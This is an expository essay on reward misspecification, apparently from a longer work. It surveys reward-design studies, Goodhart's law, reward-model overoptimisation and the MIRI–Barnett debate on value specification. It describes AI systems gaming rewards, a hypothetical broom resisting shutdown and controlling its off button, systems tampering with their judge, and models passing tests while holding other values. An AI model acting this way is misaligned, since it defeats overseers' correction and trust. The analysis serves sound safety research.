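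The third check catches rewards that pass the second. Suppose that a successful drive totals 10, staying parked totals 0 and a crash totals −50, which puts all three in the right order. Driving and staying parked are equally good under this reward when the probability p of success satisfies

10p − 50(1 − p) = 0,

which gives p = 5/6. The reward therefore favours setting out whenever the car crashes on fewer than one trip in six. Knox and colleagues turned the same calculation into kilometres per crash and compared the nine rewards with American drivers. None of the rewards required safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. The most cautious would favour driving even if the car crashed 2,000 times as often as that. One of the nine came from a paper about a racing video game, to which road-safety standards hardly apply.

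A small crash penalty can reasonably be defended as a deliberate aid to learning. If the penalty is too large, an agent that can't yet drive well learns never to move, so it never improves. Knox and colleagues accept this problem but suggest solving it separately, for example by starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car's driving improves. Booth and colleagues likewise recommend writing two rewards, one to define the task and another to help the agent learn it.

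Many designers seem to use one function both to state the goal and to give the optimiser hints about how to reach it. The driving survey is therefore weaker evidence that designers cannot state what good driving is, because most of those it covered were studying algorithms in simulation and may not have been trying to. They still passed the function to an optimiser, though, which cannot distinguish the hints from the goal.

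### Checking a written reward against a person's rankings

Comparing two drives uses an ability that people often have even when they write bad rewards, which is judging which of two outcomes is better. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, extend the check from one pair to many. Their *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* measures how far a reward puts a set of behaviours in the same order as a person does:

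coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person. The result ranges from −1, when one order is the reverse of the other, to 1, when the two are identical.

The driving example illustrates the coefficient if we add a fourth option, a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of success and a 10 per cent chance of a crash. Its expected total is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, whereas a person would presumably rank it below. Four options make six pairs, and the two rankings agree on five of them. With no ties, the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. It weights every pair equally, however, so it doesn't reflect that the one disagreement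 is about a one-in-ten chance of a crash.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient in Hungry Thirsty with 11 practitioners, using rewards mainly from Booth's participants. In each round, practitioners saw two rewards and a supposed domain expert's ranking of 12 sample behaviours, and had to choose the reward that fitted the expert's preferences. They chose the reward that trained the better agent 65 per cent of the time when they looked at the rewards alone, and 93 per cent of the time with the coefficient. Three practitioners made no mistakes even without it.

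The gain is large for such a small study, but the conditions were favourable. The expert's ranking came from the task's true measure, so the coefficient showed participants how closely each reward matched the right answer. A real expert would have to rank the behaviours by hand and might rank some wrongly. Participants also only had to choose between two finished rewards, which is easier than writing one.

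A second study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), set a harder task. Eleven practitioners chose the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft must touch down between two flags. This time the preferences were a person's own, as one of the researchers had watched 148 pairs of clips and picked the better landing in each. Agents trained on the rewards of the six practitioners who saw the coefficient landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for the other five. Both averages are very uncertain because the groups were so small. Even the practitioners who saw the coefficient changed their weights 44 times on average. The researchers then trained a reward model directly on the preferences.

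Handwritten rewards may still be worth keeping as a starting point. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that correcting a flawed written reward with people's preferences works substantially better than learning a reward from preferences alone. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues had already proposed treating a written reward as evidence of what its designer wants.

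Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, try to prevent the errors earlier. In their procedure, the designer lists a task's objectives and asks why each one matters, so that "avoid traffic" becomes "minimise time". The designer then finds a measure for each objective, such as the length of the trip in seconds, and removes measures that duplicate others. Finally, the designer answers "would you rather" questions to narrow down the weights. Shi and Knox have not yet tested the procedure on users. It also assumes that every objective has a measurable stand-in. Their example for passenger discomfort is a passenger satisfaction score, which someone would still have to obtain.

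### What toy worlds can show

The trained participants who got the four numbers wrong after an hour could have stated the goal exactly, but they added hints and misjudged the totals. People may do worse with a goal like running a company well, because a larger world has more layouts that the designer never tries. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a task whose true measure is already known, and that finding such a measure is often a challenge. Their study therefore shows that people often write the wrong objective, but it can't show that they are unable to write a correct one.

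The difference matters if we hope to have a machine write the objective. Someone who knew to check could have caught many of these errors with a few lines of arithmetic, and a language model that writes rewards could do the same. In a world as small as Hungry Thirsty, a program can even calculate the best policy under a proposed reward and show it to the designer before any training, but no one can do that for driving in a city.

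Evidence from larger simulations comes closer to supporting the stronger claim. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examines HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated human-like robot, with handwritten rewards for walking and crawling. Of the 67 policies the researchers trained, nine earned more than 75 per cent of the available reward. Two of the researchers watched the results and judged all nine unnatural. To rule out a quirk of training, they also wrote simple control programs by hand, which earned similar rewards by hopping while facing backwards or by rocking in place.

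This finding comes from only one benchmark and two raters, both of whom co-wrote the paper. But it matches what practitioners now expect. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of such cases, reports that most experienced developers assume a typical reward function has loopholes, and it advises distrusting a new one even after extensive testing.

Unlike Hungry Thirsty, the walking robot also has a goal that is hard to write as a formula. Requiring the robot to face forwards would rule out the backward hopping, but it would not make the gait natural. The two raters easily recognised a bad walk, giving the humanoid's movements the lowest possible score for naturalness in 70 of 73 ratings, but their scores do not provide a formula for rewarding a good one.

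## What an optimiser needs from an objective

An optimiser could in principle use the raters' verdicts on the walking robots directly, without a formula, but it would need a very large number of them. In one experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), a reward model scored 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts. At ten seconds per answer, a person would need about 2,900 hours to score them all.

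A stated objective is in a form an optimiser can use if it meets three demands:

1. It gives a score to any candidate the search may produce.
2. It is cheap enough to consult as often as the search requires.
3. It ranks candidates correctly where the search ends up.

The points in CoastRunners met the first two requirements, since the game could score any route with very little computation. They failed only on ranking, because they put staying in the lagoon above finishing the race. The order of the scores matters much more than their size. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of an objective that overrates every output by the same amount. The output with the highest score is still the best one.

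Correct ranking is the hardest demand to meet because people usually test an objective on ordinary candidates, while the optimiser returns an extreme one. Suppose an objective scores 999 in every 1,000 candidates correctly and gives the other an absurdly high score. Someone who checks 20 candidates has a 98 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong. A search that keeps the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates will return a faulty one 63 per cent of the time, and a search through 10,000 almost always will. Learned objectives are especially prone to this problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that strong optimisation pushes a model towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where its scores are least reliable.

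### Picking the best of a thousand

A search can be misleading even when the objective has no such faults and is merely imprecise. Suppose the true values of 1,000 candidates follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The objective scores each candidate as its true value plus an independent error, which follows the same distribution.

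Someone who could pick by true value would get about 3.2 on average, the expected maximum of 1,000 such draws. The scores are more spread out than the true values, with a standard deviation of √2, so the highest score averages about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6. A formula in Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gives the part of that score which is real:

expected true value = score × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error)) = 4.6 × 1/2 = 2.3

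The winner is therefore half as good as it looks. It is still much better than a random pick, but someone with a perfect measure could have done as well by searching only about 55 candidates.

This is the mildest form of *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." With errors like these, more searching still helps. The best of a million candidates would have an expected score of 6.9 and an expected true value of 3.4. The person's expected disappointment grows from 2.3 points to 3.4, but they also get a better candidate.

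That conclusion depends on the shape of the errors. An error is *heavy-tailed* if its chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows, so enormous errors are rare but not negligible. Suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x², for any x above 1. The largest of 1,000 such errors is typically close to 40, while hardly any true value exceeds 3. The winner is almost always the candidate with the largest error, and its expected true value is below 0.1. With a million candidates, it is even closer to 0, the expected value of a random pick. A small search does better than both of these larger ones, so the winner's expected true value first rises and then falls back as the search grows.

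*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both results for candidates that score above a threshold, assuming that the error is independent of the true value. If the error's tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than the true value's, raising the threshold eventually brings the expected true value back to the average of all candidates. If the error's tail is thinner than any exponential and the true value has no upper bound, the expected true value grows without limit as the threshold rises.

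As a safeguard, developers who train a language model on a reward often penalise its *KL divergence*, a measure of how far its output probabilities have moved from those of the model they started with. With heavy-tailed rewards, a model can still reach any expected reward, however high, with almost no divergence, by occasionally producing an output with an enormous score. Capping the reward prevents this.

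Kwa and colleagues tested two openly available reward models on tens of thousands of texts and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. This is only partly good news, because the favourable theorem also requires errors to be independent of quality, and they think this condition probably fails in practice. For example, a reward model that overrates confident answers makes larger errors on those answers than on others.

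### Reward models past their peak

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured what happens when optimisation against a reward model continues for too long. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score, which they called the gold score, as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers used most of them to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

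They then optimised against the proxies in two ways. *Best-of-n* generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, whereas reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. In both cases the proxy's score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these curves fitted:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

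reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how quickly the gold score improves at first, and β how quickly the proxy stops being a good guide. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results of searches of up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. With a larger language model, the gold score peaked at almost the same distance as with a smaller one.

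Independent, normally distributed noise cannot explain the fall, because with such noise the true value would keep rising with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the proxy's failure mainly to unfamiliar outputs. For example, if longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data, the proxy may learn to score length itself highly. Optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in that data, well past the point where extra length helps. Gao and colleagues had seen this happen in other experiments.

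The experiment measured the difference between the proxy and the gold model, which was itself only a stand-in for people. It left out any difference between the labels and what people want, such as when evaluators mistook a hovering robot hand for a grasping one.

Researchers have since found the same effect with newer models. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and asked how much improvement a given amount of preference data can support. For an idealised version of the problem, they proved that

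gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of the true rewards, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. More search raises this limit only until K reaches the logarithm, and after that only more data can. Data helps slowly, too. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by just 37 per cent.

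In their experiments, the best gold score reached with each amount of data closely followed the square root of log M. They compare the whole process to choosing among draws from a normal distribution using noisy comparisons, which is similar to the example of the thousand candidates above. However, a model again supplied the preferences, and the experiments selected or reweighted existing answers without training a language model on the reward.

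Studies that do train a model report similar declines. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which uses written criteria as the reward, a medical model's gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while its proxy score climbed to 72 per cent. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model that showed no visible improvement at any stage. Its accuracy on 84 held-out examples was 50 per cent at step 15, 44 per cent at step 30 and 33 per cent at step 45, while its reward rose. On a larger set of 320 examples, the trained model got 141 wrong that it had previously got right, and 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers had also gained citations and legal jargon.

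True quality often rises and then falls during optimisation, but not always. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* summarises a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which true quality can also improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. The outcome depends on how the objective's errors relate to the behaviour that optimisation favours.

### What happens to the things left out

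An objective can also fail because it omits something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a system that recommends content. Its true value is the sum of four things its designers care about: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Because attention and space are limited, the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement, because community well-being is very hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure.

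Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 each and diversity and well-being at 6 each, for a total of 16, and that none can fall below 0. Optimisation first uses the spare capacity and then takes from diversity and well-being. If all four reach 5 at the same point along the way, the total is 20, the highest possible. But the stated objective keeps rising until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are 0. The total is then about 14.1, less than at the start.

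Under the conditions of the general theorem, optimising any fixed objective that omits at least one attribute eventually pushes true value below any given level. More of each attribute must be better, and the attributes must compete for limited resources. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, as happens, for instance, when each attribute brings suitably diminishing returns. Finally, some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. In the example, no attribute can fall below 0, so the damage stops at 14.1.

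Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two methods can avoid this problem. In the first, the system keeps every attribute the objective leaves out at its current level, and a suitable objective over the rest can then only improve matters. In the second, the designers regularly replace the objective with one that covers whatever matters most at that point. This works if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often the designers intervene. Combining the two methods leads to the best possible state. These results require people to know what currently matters most and to remain able to change the objective.

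### When no change of behaviour can backfire

Ideally, improving on a stated objective would never make things worse. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a stated and a true reward *hackable* if there are two policies where the stated reward is higher for one and the true reward is higher for the other. Otherwise the rewards are *unhackable*.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1. A reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which are worth more together. A reward of 1 each for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable even though it omits the kitchen, because whenever it ranks one set of rooms above another, the first set is truly worth at least as much.

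This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot always cleans the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom nine times out of ten. The stated reward favours the first robot, by 1 to an average of 0.9, but the true reward favours the second, by an average of 1.9 to 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every policy is allowed, including those that choose at random, a stated reward is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equal. Considering only policies that are close to the best under the stated reward doesn't help. With a finite set of policies, however, there is always a useful reward that is unhackable without being a perfect copy of the true one.

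Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts an objective as hackable even if it misranks only policies that no training process would find. They remark that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so a dishwashing reward that undervalues solving climate change is not much of a worry.

### Tasks that no reward for single steps can express

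A person may know exactly which behaviour is acceptable and still be unable to express it as the usual kind of reward, a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the current state and action. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove that some tasks have no such reward. In one of their examples, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever that is. A Markov reward can't express this task because the agent's position doesn't show which way it has been moving.

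A smaller case shows why. Suppose an agent visits two rooms once each, presses either a left or a right switch in each, and should press different switches in the two rooms. Let L₁ and R₁ be the rewards for pressing left and right in the first room, and L₂ and R₂ the rewards in the second. The acceptable totals are L₁ + R₂ and R₁ + L₂, and the unacceptable totals are L₁ + L₂ and R₁ + R₂. Both pairs of totals have the same sum, so no choice of rewards can make both unacceptable totals lower than both acceptable ones.

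This does not contradict the existence argument of Leike and colleagues, who needed a reward for only one good course of behaviour. A designer can easily reward going left and then right, but this rules out the other acceptable answer. The designer can also include the first choice in the state, so that the reward in the second room can depend on it. Abel and colleagues note that rewards which depend on the whole history are harder to learn, because the number of possible histories grows quickly.

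They also provide efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward or show that none exists, if the environment is finite and fully known. Knowing the environment matters because a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives exact conditions for three more kinds of task: those with several objectives, those involving attitudes to risk, and *modal* tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does.

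### Whether Goodhart's law sets a limit on optimisation

Maier and colleagues conclude from results of this kind that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation. They hold that the stated goal will always differ from the true one, so the outcome of strong optimisation depends on how that difference is distributed. If the true goal has a heavier tail than the difference, optimisation remains useful. As the tail of the difference gets heavier, further optimisation becomes useless and then harmful. Nobody can write the true goal as a formula, so nobody can measure that tail or say in advance where the harm begins. To limit optimisation, developers could stop training early to leave a safety margin, for example, or restrict the size of the model.

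They consider the harmful case a plausible default because a system with many abilities can drift in many directions that its objective does not constrain. Their evidence is mostly theoretical. The mathematical results they cite cover particular families of distributions, and being unable to measure a tail does not suggest that it is heavy. In the thousand-candidate example, errors are independent of true value, so even the heaviest tail leaves the person no worse off than a random pick would. Optimisation can do worse than a random pick only if the errors are related to the true value, as they are when a system gains revenue by giving up community well-being.

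A natural reply is that limited optimisation of a good enough objective suffices. Skalse and colleagues point out that a hackable objective is far from certain to be hacked. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser definition, under which reward hacking occurs only if the optimised policy does worse on the true reward than some base policy, such as typical human driving. An objective can therefore be wrong in many ways without causing reward hacking in this sense.

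The results in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) support both sides. The paper studies an agent that knows its environment and finds the best policy for a fixed objective that scores outcomes. Under the paper's conditions, such an agent tends to cause a catastrophe unless its designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Random or simple behaviour is safe, because doing that much damage takes competence. The paper also proves that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces valuable results.

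The two sides therefore agree that optimisation should stop somewhere and disagree mainly about whether anyone can tell where. Maier and colleagues are right that a designer can't calculate the stopping point in advance. But Gao and colleagues found their peaks by checking the optimised answers against the gold model, and developers can do much the same by asking people to judge fresh samples during training. They will notice a decline only after it has begun, which is acceptable for a chatbot that has become too wordy, but not where Wiener's condition applies and the system acts too quickly or irrevocably for anyone to step in.

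### What a translator would have to get right

A language model could agree with a person about every ordinary example and still write an objective that fails. Agreement on typical outputs is evidence about where the optimiser's search begins, but the search may end far from there. A better test is to run the optimiser on the objective and then ask the person about the highest-scoring outputs, including the strange ones. The person may have no settled opinion about some of these for the model to match.

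A translator that can revise the objective during the search has an advantage over one that writes it only once. Gao and colleagues calculated what happens if developers collect fresh judgements and train a new reward model k times over the same total distance d. If α and β stay the same each time, the final gold score is βd log k higher than with a single reward model. Retraining reduces the damage from unfamiliar outputs but not the loss from ordinary noise.

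If a language model scores every candidate itself, its scores become the stated objective, and a long enough search will tend to find outputs that the model overrates.

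## Whether a model that understands us thereby supplies the objective

A language model can't score outcomes well without knowing what people want. It is tempting to conclude that once models do know, the problem of the objective is solved, but this runs together three separate things:

- *Understanding*: a system can predict what people would want or approve of.
- *Value identification*: people have a function they can consult to tell wanted outcomes from unwanted ones.
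- *Motivation*: the system acts to bring about the wanted outcomes, even when nobody is checking.

A con man may understand a victim's wishes very well without caring about them, and he won't answer questions about them honestly. A reward model provides a rough form of value identification but doesn't pursue anything itself. Of the six premises, understanding is premise 3, value identification is premise 4, and motivation is premise 6. Value identification also includes premise 5 if the function has to remain accurate when an optimiser maximises it.

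Much of the debate about how a model's understanding of people relates to the objective has involved the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has worked on the risks of advanced AI since long before language models. Nate Soares of MIRI suggested a good test question: if Alice is in labour and needs to get to hospital, but your car has a flat tyre, what do you do? Soares accepts that GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in 2023, can answer questions like this, and the dispute is about what that ability implies.

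### The burning building and the broom

The older argument is best known from *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a 2007 essay by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. In its example, your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and you use a wheelchair and can't go in to rescue her. You have a device called the Outcome Pump, which keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. The Pump doesn't take instructions in English, so you pick out your mother from a photograph and set the device to favour futures in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, away from the building's centre.

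If you rule out explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. The Pump also has a regret button, and it treats any future in which you press the button as extremely bad, but in the story a burning beam kills you before you can reach it.

Someone who wishes for their mother to be saved wants her alive, unhurt and not traumatised, and would prefer that the family dog survive too. Yudkowsky argues that nobody can list in advance which of these values will matter, because nobody can foresee all the ways a powerful device might grant the wish. He concludes, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." A full description of a person's judgements would be finite but long.

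The Outcome Pump has no understanding, so the story can't show that a machine with understanding would make the same mistake. Yudkowsky added a note in 2024 saying he had never meant it to. He wrote that the essay is about how much has to go into what a superintelligence wants, not about what it would fail to predict.

MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, Soares's 2017 talk at Google, uses an example from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the workshop. Soares imagines that Mickey scored the broom 1 for a full cauldron and 0 for an empty one. Mickey's own scoring would also include −10 for a flooded workshop, −1,000,000 for a death, +0.2 for a funny result, and much else.

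The missing terms are only part of the trouble. The broom maximises its *expected* score, so it never has a reason to stop. Suppose one more bucket raises the probability that the cauldron is full from 99.9 to 99.95 per cent, and raises the chance of a flood by one percentage point. The broom gains 0.0005 and fetches the bucket. By Mickey's scoring the same bucket is worth

0.0005 − 0.01 × 10 = −0.0995.

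Switching the broom off would also lower its expected score, so it has a reason to prevent this. Soares considers rewarding the broom for stopping when someone presses a button, but then the broom has a reason to control whether anyone presses the button.

Neither example implies that people must write out their values by hand, and *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) recommends against it. The paper considers training a system on outcomes labelled good or bad, much as programmers train one to recognise cats. But from examples of happy people and suffering people, the system might learn to value human-shaped things that say they are happy, and build animatronic ones.

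Soares also argues that a system can work out what its designers intended without being motivated to act on it. People know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but they use contraceptives anyway.

### Would a clever machine misread us so badly?

Some researchers found stories like these absurd. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, Loosemore discusses a hypothetical machine that is told to maximise human pleasure and puts everyone on a dopamine drip. The machine is supposedly too clever for anyone to stop, yet it believes that benevolence could mean forcing people into something violently against their will. Loosemore considers this combination incoherent and blames it on the assumption that such a machine would never doubt its own conclusions, which he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility.

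Loosemore's remedy is *checking code*, which would step in whenever the machine's plan seemed to conflict with what its programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had objected to a similar idea, arguing that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore asks why the machine would do that without first checking whether they minded.

Sotala gives a clearer version of the argument in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* (2015). In this version, programmers test an AI on a series of requests, such as stacking blocks, turning off the lights and writing a sonnet. Each request requires a great deal of knowledge about what the programmers mean. An AI that ignored enough context to read "make people happy" as "put them on drips" would also write a sonnet when asked to stack blocks, so it would fail its tests long before it was dangerous.

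This has held up as a prediction about understanding, since language models do read requests in context, but it is weaker on motivation. Sotala describes an acquaintance, by their own account very high on the psychopathy spectrum, who believed until a rather late age that people cried deliberately to win sympathy. This person was still socially successful, even charismatic. An AI might similarly pass its tests by behaving correctly while holding different values. Sotala therefore defends only a weak claim, that human values are harder to learn and internalise than most other concepts.

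In 2013 Rob Bensinger, who later joined MIRI, summed up the opposing view in the phrase "the genie knows, but doesn't care". In the central passage, which Barnett (2023) quotes in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Bensinger argues that programmers must write a machine's first goal while they still understand human values imperfectly. The machine may later understand those values completely, but by then it acts on the goal it already has. The programmers can't just tell it to adopt better values once it is clever enough, because they must write that instruction in code too, at a stage when nothing in the machine specifies what "better" means.

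The argument depends heavily on Bensinger's assumption that programmers would have to fix the goal before the machine could understand an ordinary sentence. Language models understood ordinary sentences while still far too weak to take over anything, so developers can now use that understanding when they set the goal. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect this level of language ability so early. He also now doubts the essay's assumption that anyone could give such a machine a handwritten goal.

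### Barnett's argument from GPT-4

Barnett argues that MIRI's researchers should have become more optimistic when they saw GPT-4. His argument has three premises:

1. They said it would be hard to obtain an explicit function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person, and that this was an important part of the problem.
2. GPT-4 comes close to judging outcomes that well.
3. It does so legibly, so people can ask a model whether an outcome is good and use its answers as the function.

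He concludes that this part of the problem is easier than they said. He doesn't claim that they expected AI to lack understanding, that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that the rest of the problem is solved. His argument depends mainly on legibility, because a system that merely understood people might lie about what it knew or stay silent.

One commenter, whose summary Barnett largely accepted, put the point in terms of complexity. If someone in 2000 had shown you a 100-line program that captured human values, you would have concluded that those values were fairly simple. GPT-4 is a vastly longer program, but it models much more than values, so its model of them must be simpler than the whole program. This did not reassure Bensinger, because GPT-4 can learn many very complicated things. He has a point, since human values could be simpler than GPT-4 and still be very complicated.

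The practical version of the argument is better. Programmers no longer have to write down human values to refer to them, because a few lines of code can ask a language model what is good. A sceptic in the discussion replied that a few lines of code can also dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answers, yet nobody thinks telephones solved the problem of specifying human values. Bensinger similarly asked what anyone gains by consulting an AI when they could already consult a person.

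They gain more judgements, because a model can score every candidate while the optimiser runs. This makes human-like judgement practical to use as an objective, which is real progress on premise 4. But the judgement is no better than the one available by telephone.

### What MIRI originally claimed

Yudkowsky replied under Barnett's post that at no point since 1996 had he thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people would approve of. In his view, the question about Alice was always going to be easy, and the difficulty was getting something into a machine's preferences. He thought the complexity of human values made this harder because there is more to get in. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would need bearings, though they were never the main obstacle to building one.

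Barnett replied that he had explicitly said he was not accusing anyone of expecting AI to lack understanding. His claim was about value identification, and he had quotations to support it. Soares warned in his paper on value learning that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". A page on Arbital, apparently by Yudkowsky, described the ideal as a function that takes a physical description of the universe and returns its true value. According to the page, no formal proposal for the intended indirect version had survived criticism as of 2017.

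Bensinger read Soares's warning differently, as being about finding the part of a machine's internal model that represents a person's preferences and connecting it to the machine's goals, which is much more delicate than asking a question. He agreed that MIRI had counted value specification as part of the problem, though a "smallish but nontrivial" part compared with reliably aiming a machine at anything at all.

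Barnett is right that MIRI did not treat motivation as the only difficulty. In the 2017 talk, Soares said that the critical work was mostly in designing a good way to learn values and in connecting the optimiser to the result. But Barnett quotes no passage in which anyone predicted that a machine would get the question about Alice wrong. Soares recalls telling staff at an AI company, in late 2021 or early 2022, that ethical questions would be no harder for language models than other questions. The function MIRI wanted also had to be safe for a superintelligence to maximise, and nobody had such a function in 2017 or has one now.

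The examples did mislead people, though. Someone who reads about a broom that can't safely fill a cauldron will expect AI to have trouble with errands. A colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares explained that the examples were meant to illustrate a gap in theory: nobody could write a formal description of an optimiser that fills a bucket without serious side effects. That gap may still exist, but it is less informative than it once seemed about systems that people instruct in English.

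### Whether ordinary judgement is good enough

Barnett thinks an ordinary person's judgement is the right standard, and the example of the burning building supports him. Yudkowsky's essay is about the judgements that "you would make", and anyone would know that blowing up the building was a bad idea. Barnett also asks whether a very moral and intelligent person who acquired godlike powers would destroy the world despite their good intentions. If not, he sees no reason to demand better judgement from a machine.

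Soares replied that the hard part is singling out concepts that are "robustly worth optimizing for", rather than knowing to call an ambulance for Alice. He thinks some people might eventually build a wonderful civilisation if they could run as computer programs and make many copies of themselves. But their ability to do so involves reflecting, arguing and changing their minds, and little of that ability shows up in their answers to ethical dilemmas. Another commenter observed that a good neighbour isn't necessarily a good judge or general, and that people have thought very little about how to be a good god-emperor.

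The right standard depends on what the optimiser is for. Ordinary judgement is enough for getting Alice to hospital. But ordinary people disagree about what the world should look like in 500 years, and many have no settled view. A model that matched their views perfectly would still not supply an objective here, for the same reason that it couldn't close a preferential gap without adding something of its own.

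Not everyone on MIRI's side demands the higher standard. In one reply to Barnett, the writer says a machine that built a particular piece of technology and then shut itself down would be enough, without having to solve any problems of moral philosophy. The writer still considers this far beyond current methods, because getting even that limited goal into a superintelligence means specifying a great deal. Developers also can't safely let it practise in situations where a mistake would destroy the world.

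Barnett asked for a prediction of something in this area that humans could do but models still could not by 2028. Soares proposed training a model only on data up to 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He did not expect the models then on the horizon to come up with the kind of indirect answer that researchers later proposed, such as having the machine do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. The experiment is possible in principle, but he called it only a tangential test. Even a model that invented the idea might apply it badly, because small errors in its understanding of how people reflect could lead to large differences in the result.

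### Whether answers to questions make a safe objective

Suppose we turn the question about Alice into an objective for a planning program. The program proposes thousands of ways to get her to hospital, and a language model scores a description of each. The model will probably rank an ambulance above a stolen car, but the program keeps whichever plan scores highest. That plan's description may omit that the driver is drunk, or include a phrase that happens to raise the model's scores. The model's sensible answer to the original question is no evidence of how well it will score such plans.

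Soares expects a bad result even if developers could make a powerful system pursue GPT-4's idea of morality. He wrote that extraordinary amounts of optimisation in that direction are "not the sort of thing that makes for a nice future".

A commenter pressed Barnett on what the trained system would pursue. It might pursue outcomes that the judging model rates as good, in which case it could gain by tampering with the judge. It might pursue outcomes that the judge *would* rate as good if it were working normally, which removes the reason to tamper. Or it might pursue outcomes that really are good. Barnett tentatively chose the second. The commenter then described a system that finds harmful text which the judge rates highly even when working normally. The system would produce that text because its motivation matches the judging function perfectly and the function is wrong about the text.

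Barnett largely accepts the general point. He expects "weird bugs" if anyone optimises a human-level specification of our values to the extreme, so he thinks superintelligence would still require better ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. He is more hopeful about AI of roughly human level, where he gives better than even odds that using a model's judgements as the reward would work to his satisfaction, provided developers also solve the problem of motivation. Millions of such systems could then help with the more capable ones that follow.

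The two sides therefore agree that a model's answers would eventually fail as an objective, but disagree about how much useful work people could get done first. Another commenter set out a view close to MIRI's, on which an AI that can speed up safety research is already near the dangerous level. Each generation that helps to build the next also adds to the total optimisation, so errors that are harmless in one system may not stay harmless. Barnett's plan needs a range of abilities in which AI is strong enough to help but optimisation is still weak enough for human-level judgement to remain reliable. We can't infer how wide that range is from GPT-4's success at ordinary questions.

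### What good answers reveal about motivation

A model that correctly answers the question about Alice might care about her, or it might produce the answer for some other reason. One defender of MIRI's view argued that training corrects beliefs much more reliably than preferences, because reality "bites back" when a system has false beliefs. A system that reasons badly about people will probably also reason badly about economics and perform worse, whereas a system can be just as good at economics without valuing human welfare.

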